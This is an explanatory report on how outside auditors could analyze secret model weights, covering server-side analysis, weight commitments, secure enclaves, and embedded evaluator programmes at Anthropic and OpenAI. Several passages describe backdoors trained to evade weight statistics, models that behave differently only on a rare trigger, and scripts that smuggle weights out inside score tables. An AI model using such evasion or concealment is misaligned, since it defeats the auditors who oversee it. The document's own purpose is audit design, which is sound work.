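A precise enough interface could reveal everything the raw weights contain about the model's function, but it could not support open-ended questions and also keep the weights secret. An analyst who holds $W_{OV}$ can test a new relation on every token, or look for a connection that no known text activates, without having planned for either. An interface that allowed the same freedom would have to return enough to reconstruct the matrix, so keeping the matrix secret requires restricting the questions or the number of answers. That restriction matters little for statistics chosen in advance, such as the eigenvalues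 of each OV circuit, because the developer can compute them where the weights already are.

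## Running the analysis on a developer's servers

A developer that won't release its weights can still run calculations on them for someone else. In server-side analysis, a program reads the weight matrices on the developer's machines, and only the results leave.

The analysis takes little computation. Wang's complete communication map, which scores every connection between heads, neurons and vocabulary matrices, took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. Multiplying out the full matrices for the larger model would have taken about $10^{17}$ operations, and the factored calculation reduced the computation per pair by a factor of 1,024.

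The arithmetic grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the width. An ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) model with four times the layers and five times the width of Pythia-6.9B would have about 100 times as many parameters and need about 2,000 times the arithmetic. At the same speed, the map would take 15 days on one such card, or under four hours on 100. A company that trains models of this size has far more hardware than that.

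Staff time is a more serious constraint. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may lack staff experienced in setting up safeguards for outside access, and that any they do have may be busy. They suggest adopting shared standards to shorten negotiations and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

### Four designs

| Design | What the researcher can do | What the developer risks | What can fail |
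|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of scores | Request statistics chosen in advance | Disclosing the architecture | New questions, and coding errors that no outsider can see |
| Submitted code, reviewed output | Run any analysis that passes review | Weights hidden in the output | Debugging and quick changes of plan |
| Sealed interactive environment | Explore the matrices and run the model, then take out approved results | Secrets copied from a screen or memorized | Use of outside tools, and privacy from the developer |
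| Work on site | Also read code and documents and talk to staff | Trade secrets carried to rivals | Independence, and publication of the evidence |

With a fixed menu, the developer publishes a list of statistics, such as the eigenvalues of every OV circuit, and computes them with public code. Wang released his code with fixed random seeds, so a developer could use it with few changes. However, outsiders cannot inspect the intermediate steps, and errors there can still produce plausible numbers. The library that gave Elhage and colleagues the wrong norms did this, and a loader that skipped folding would too. As a safeguard, the developer can run the same program on GPT-2 small, where anyone can check the results. This tests the calculation but not the step that loads the secret model.

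Researchers who submit their own code can run analyses that nobody thought to put on a menu. McDougall and colleagues, for example, understood their copy-suppression head only after putting the unembedding matrix on the query side of the QK circuit. But output from unfamiliar code is harder to review, because numbers can carry hidden data. Suppose a script reports a table of 28,512 composition scores in 32-bit precision and uses the last 16 bits of each score to store weights. Each table then contains 57 kilobytes of hidden data, and four tables can hold one head's OV circuit. Rounding the scores to three decimal places removes those bits. A dishonest script could still return weights in place of scores, so the reviewer has to read the code as well as the output.

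Debugging is also awkward, because error messages may contain values from the matrices and a cautious developer would suppress them. The researcher can test the code on an open model with a similar architecture, but only if the developer says what the architecture is.

NNsight and NDIF, the library and hosting service for open-weight models, are the closest working example of submitted code. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight converts the researcher's Python code into an intervention graph rather than running it immediately. The graph lists operations and the points where they connect to the model. NNsight supports 217 basic tensor operations and can check the shapes of matrices before anything runs. NDIF receives the graph as a text file, executes it alongside the model and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large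 for one machine, NDIF sends the graph to every group of processors that holds part of the weights.

These graphs can also change weights and contain training loops, so they would support most of the experiments described in earlier sections. A developer with secret weights could adopt the format, since a list of known operations is easier to inspect than arbitrary code. The developer would have to add limits on the size and precision of the saved values.

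In a sealed environment, the researcher works interactively on a machine that the developer controls and cannot copy files from it. This is one way to provide what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The researcher can run ablations, train sparse autoencoders and do parameter decomposition, with each step depending on the last. The researcher could still photograph the screen, but this is a limited threat to the weights as a whole. At 1,000 numbers per screen, capturing the value and output weights of one GPT-2 head takes 99 photographs, and capturing the whole model takes about 124,000. Short secrets, such as an unusual design choice, are much easier to take out.

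Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for sensitive reviews, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened and operation performed, bans on wireless connections for outside devices, and escorts for visitors. A drawback for audits is that the developer can tell from the logs what the auditor suspects. A sealed machine may also lack the auditor's usual software.

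Researchers on site can ask staff why a matrix looks odd or which checkpoint went into a product. Developers worry that these researchers will take what they learn to a competitor. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

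### What the results disclose

Counting the values in a result is a useful first check on how much it can reveal. The table compares several results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

| Result | Numbers returned | Relative to the parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Copying score of every head | 144 | 0.0001% |
| Eigenvalues of every OV circuit | 9,216 | 0.007% |
| Composition scores of all head pairs | 28,512 | 0.02% |
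| Neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, with labels | 422,781 | 0.3% |
| Top 20 input and output tokens of every neuron | 1,474,560 | 1.2% |
| Scores of all neuron pairs | 622,854,144 | 500% |

The head-pair scores amount to about 0.1% of the 28.3 million attention parameters, far too few to reconstruct the circuits. The neuron-pair scores outnumber the whole model's parameters by five to one and would take up 2.5 GB in 32-bit form, compared with 0.5 GB for the model.

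If the neuron-pair scores keep their signs, an analyst can also use them to recover the neurons' directions. Each score is the dot product of one neuron's reading direction and another's writing direction, both scaled to length one. Factoring the table of scores gives the writing directions of the first 11 layers and the reading directions of the last 11, up to one 768 × 768 transformation that they all share. The attention heads, the biases and the lengths of the vectors are still missing, so the result is not a working copy of the model. Wang's scores are absolute values, which makes the factoring harder, but a developer shouldn't rely on that difficulty for protection. Returning only the strongest pairs is safer and keeps the connections that an analyst would look at first.

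A reader can infer the architecture from even a small table. Labels such as "layer 4, head 11" show the number of layers and heads, and 64 nonzero eigenvalues per head imply a head width of 64. The reader can estimate the width of the residual stream from Wang's chance level. If the squared scores of most neuron pairs average about 0.0013, or 1/768, the width is about 768.

Charnock and colleagues include a model's hidden dimensions in the intellectual property that evaluators might uncover. To hide such details, a developer could replace layer numbers with approximate depths and raw scores with percentiles. The developer would then have to run some of the statistics itself, because Wang's method for selecting connections compares pairs that are the same number of layers apart, so it needs exact layer numbers.

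A neuron's output token list reveals more about its weights when it includes numerical scores. Each score is a linear equation in the 768 entries of the neuron's writing direction, so anyone who has the unembedding matrix can calculate that direction from 768 scored tokens. Twenty tokens without scores only narrow it down. But the tokens themselves can be sensitive, for example if they include names from private training data or show which words activate a safety feature. Charnock and colleagues warn that similar knowledge about safety classifiers could help attackers if it leaked.

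If a menu item lets researchers choose a direction and returns its interaction with a head, enough requests reveal the head's weights, as they would through an activation API. The developer therefore has to limit the total number of values released across all researchers' requests, since researchers may share their results.

### Verifying which model the developer analyzed

A table of scores does not show which weights it came from. The developer might have loaded an old checkpoint by mistake or chosen a safer model on purpose.

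Before the analysis, the developer can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of the weight files, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. This makes it possible to detect if the developer later substitutes different weights. Mixing a secret random number into the hash prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. The developer can also hash each attention head separately and combine the results into one published fingerprint. It can then show an auditor one head's weights, and the auditor can confirm that they match the commitment.

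This allows an auditor to spot-check the developer's results. Suppose the developer reports the singular values of all 144 OV circuits in GPT-2 small but has falsified those of 14 heads. An auditor who opens five heads at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one false entry. If the values for only one head are false, the chance is 3.5%. Opening more heads improves these odds but discloses more of the model. An auditor working in a sealed environment could check every head without taking any weights out of it.

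A hash does not prove that the public product uses the weights that were hashed. The auditor can send prompts to the product and compare its token probabilities with those from the committed model. Small differences are hard to interpret, because the product may use quantized weights or different hardware. A close match does not rule out a second model that behaves differently only when a rare trigger appears. Developers also update their products, so the auditor needs to repeat the comparison.

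Secure hardware can tie a result to the program and weights that produced it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it loaded. If that program hashes the weights before analyzing them, the signed output shows that the agreed code ran on the committed weights. The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, but not the developer's word.

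A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical certificate that a result follows from the committed weights and a public program, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the analysis itself.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both technologies would probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before developers could deploy them reliably at scale. They added that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

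Such proofs are relatively easy to produce for static analysis. Computing all 28,512 head-pair scores takes about 100 billion multiplications, slightly fewer than running GPT-2 small once on a full-length text. It also avoids the softmax and GELU functions, which are awkward for proof systems built on exact integer arithmetic. A proof for the map would not show which model answers the public's questions. To show that, the developer would need to prove that individual replies came from the committed weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on "provable inference for large language models".

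### Audits and exploratory research

A fixed menu of statistics suits an audit because the auditor can set the questions and thresholds before seeing any results. Auditors and others can compare models or successive checkpoints on the same statistics, and the developer cannot leave out an unfavourable result without the omission being obvious. The output is small and predictable, which simplifies security review and makes it easier to prove that the calculation was done correctly.

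But a public menu also lets the developer train weights to evade the analyses on it. In experiments by Kabra and colleagues, a simple weight statistic became less reliable against backdoors trained to evade it. An auditor could keep some of the analyses on the menu secret until the developer has committed to the weights.

In exploratory research, the questions change as results come in. Merullo and colleagues found the channel behind the name-completion task only after raw composition scores had failed to show it. If a developer's server had offered only those scores, they would have been left with the first, misleading result.

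The menu could include ablations, but the developer could not calculate every result in advance, because even GPT-2 small has about $10^{31}$ possible groups of 30 heads. The developer would have to accept requests for particular groups and run the model each time. For an audit, the menu therefore works best as a screening tool, with a sealed environment available when a score looks suspicious.

### Proposals and government access

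Policy researchers have called for such interfaces since at least 2022. They use the term "structured access" for controlled access that lets outsiders do more with a model without letting them misuse it. Bucknall and Trager argued in 2023 that researchers need more transparent interfaces than the ones companies sell, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present NNsight as a response to that argument. In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed combining deeper access with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

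Charnock and colleagues turn these ideas into three levels and relate them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying exactly what that means:

| Level | Model access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
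| AL3 | White-box, with comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

Even AL3 does not guarantee access to the weight matrices. Adding a fixed menu of static analyses to AL3 would take little effort and give evaluators some evidence from the weights.

Government institutes have mainly had access to models as running systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later tested the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with an attack on the agent that worked about half the time. This work required skill in computer security but no access to the model's weight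 matrices.

Limited time can constrain an analysis as much as limited access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is ample time to compute a set of scores, but it would leave little time to investigate a surprising one.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies have since started, but it is unclear whether either lets its evaluators read weight matrices.

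Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Two versions of a Reuters report describe Anthropic's restriction on model architecture differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that model architecture is off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details" from what METR publishes. If the architecture is off limits, METR can hardly analyze the weights itself, because the matrix shapes are part of the architecture. If only publication is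 restricted, METR could do the analysis but might have to remove the layer and head labels from the results it publishes.

Redaction can remove most of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. A similar report on weights could state that a model had passed a test, but readers might not be able to check the scores.

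OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The resources on offer include "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Since a checkpoint contains a model's weights, this wording could cover static analysis, but the terms for individual assessors mostly describe running the models:

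| Assessor | Access to models | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Sending queries to selected models and intermediate checkpoints | Four months, with agreed claims and models |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
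| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for METR and Goodfire from OpenAI's post. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access to checkpoints, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms. Sampling and querying require only level 1 access. Goodfire needs at least activations and may also see weights, but it is the least independent of the four. The post by thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

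OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. OpenAI could cite security or IP protection to withhold weights. Apollo can still publish its own conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks, and will report each request and OpenAI's answer. An evaluator with Transluce's terms could ask for a fixed set of weight statistics and publicly report any refusal.

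Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. These limits remove much of the advantage of being on site, because an evaluator who cannot talk freely to staff is almost working in a sealed environment.

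### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid all these restrictions by studying models with public weights. They can then use every method described in earlier sections, publish every matrix and let others repeat the work.

Interpretability researchers have often chosen small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. More capable open models were already available, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and hardware constraints were part of the reason. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about 1 TB of graphics memory.

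Static analysis needs less hardware than experiments that run the model. A composition score involves only two heads, so a program can load their layers from disk, compute the scores and then load the layers for the next pair. Ablations on a very large model need a cluster or a service such as NDIF.

Some open models also come with their training data, which access to weights cannot replace. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the institute's fully open system for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. Goodfire predicted how the model's behaviour would change, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

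Findings about an open model's individual components rarely carry over to a closed one, since even very similar models share few neurons and can have induction heads in different positions. General findings, such as that induction heads use the output of previous-token heads, are more likely to transfer. A backdoor or flaw introduced during one company's training will not appear in anyone else's weights.

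Open models are therefore good for developing a menu and measuring its error rates. Researchers can plant backdoors in them, check which scores change, and publish the code with expected results for several architectures. A closed developer could then run that code on its own servers, and auditors could use the error rates measured on open models to decide how much weight to give the answers.
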